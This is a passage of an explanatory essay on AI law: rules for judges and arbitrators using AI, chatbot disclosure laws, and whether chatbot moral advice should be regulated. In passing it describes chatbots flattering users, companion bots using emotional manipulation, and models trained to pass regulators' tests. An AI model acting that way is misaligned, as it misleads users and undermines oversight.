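Other courts also keep the decision for the judge, but they disagree about disclosure. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales says that they are personally responsible for whatever they produce in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, and advises against using public chatbots for legal research or analysis. But judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so the parties might never know if an English judge used ChatGPT as Padilla did.

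India's High Court of Kerala told district judges in 2025 not to use AI to reach findings or judgments under any circumstances. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI in making its decisions without first consulting the public. California's SB 574 directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80, a standard for judges, in light of newer AI. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline and doesn't specify what should change.

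SB 574 is much stricter with arbitrators, the private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to use. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) explains that an arbitrator may not delegate "any part" of the decision-making process to generative AI. An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. A court in Quebec has annulled an award because the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to AI.

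The law also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the law does not define "delegate". An arbitrator who asks AI for a summary of 2,000 pages of evidence lets software choose which facts she notices first. Finding the relevant features of a case is part of moral competence, and probably of legal competence too, so she has arguably delegated some of her judgment.

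### Rules on how a chatbot presents itself

The rules so far concern people who make decisions about others, but rules on how AI is presented also cover ordinary users. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, makers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also give a reminder at least every three hours.

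These laws help people who might mistake a machine for a person. Judging by the experiments on labels, though, they probably do little to change how much people defer to AI on moral questions.

Another California law, AB 489, bars AI systems from using terms that suggest their advice comes from a licensed health professional. This works because regulators can check a claim to hold a medical licence against a register. No licence exists for moral wisdom, so a chatbot that sounds like a wise old priest makes no claim that they could check in this way.

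China's draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, covered AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. Companies would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI, and remind them if they seemed too dependent or had used the service for two hours without a break. The draft would also bar companies from designing a service to replace a user's social life, or using "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. Days before the rules took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like agents that users had customised.

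The ban on emotional traps comes close to regulating moral advice. If a companion chatbot told the daughter that it would be heartbroken if she abandoned her father, it would probably violate the ban. The ban might not cover an ordinary chatbot that calmly recommended the care home. To apply the ban, someone would also have to judge which decisions are unreasonable.

### Private moral advice

None of these rules stops the daughter from letting a chatbot decide about her father. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so the father may have more protection from an organisation than from his own family. He could probably invoke Article 22 if the care home used software alone to reject him, but he couldn't if his daughter moved him there on a chatbot's recommendation.

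The EU AI Act offers little protection when a chatbot's family advice causes harm. It classifies systems as high-risk by the purpose their makers intend, and family advice is not a listed purpose. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user would rarely fall under this ban, even if a long series of such replies ended the user's marriage.

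Older laws sometimes reach further. In England and Wales, if the father can no longer decide for himself, his daughter may have authority to decide for him under a lasting power of attorney he gave her. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 then requires her to act in his best interests and consider his past and present wishes. Under the official code of practice, attorneys can take expert advice but generally can't let someone else make the decision. That seems to rule out letting a chatbot decide, although nobody is likely to find out if she does unless her brother takes her to court. If the father can still decide, the choice is legally his, whatever the chatbot advises her.

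Those who want more regulation can point to people who bear the consequences of a user's deference to an AI system without having agreed to it. Users can't easily protect themselves from flattery they don't notice, and companies have little commercial reason to remove it. Governments already regulate doctors and lawyers, partly because patients and clients struggle to judge the quality of the advice they get.

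But the comparison with doctors and lawyers is imperfect, because regulators can check a doctor's treatment against accepted standards and there are none for whether the father should move. Governments don't license friends, priests or columnists to give moral advice, and most people would object if they tried. A person may also choose to follow her priest's advice without understanding his reasons, and it isn't obvious why the law should forbid her to do the same with a chatbot's.

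A government that regulated the moral answers AI systems give would have to choose among them. China's 2023 rules already require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A democratic government might choose better, but it would still influence what millions of people read when they ask what is right. In the United States, such a law would also raise a free speech question that courts have not settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech.

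Enforcement would also be intrusive. A regulator would need a very broad definition of moral advice, and checking compliance might mean reading people's conversations about their families. Companies might respond by having their chatbots refuse moral questions, with the drawbacks of refusal.

These objections apply mostly to regulating the content of the advice, and less to requiring companies to test how their models give it. A regulator could write two accounts of a family quarrel with the same facts, one as the sister would tell it and one as the brother would. It could then ask a model who was in the wrong and count how often the answer favours the narrator. This wouldn't require reading anyone's private messages or deciding who was right.

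Companies might train their models to pass that particular test, and publishing the results might change users' behaviour as little as labels do. A limit on how often a model may side with the person telling the story would have more effect, but regulators would first need evidence about what limit is reasonable, since that person is sometimes in the right.
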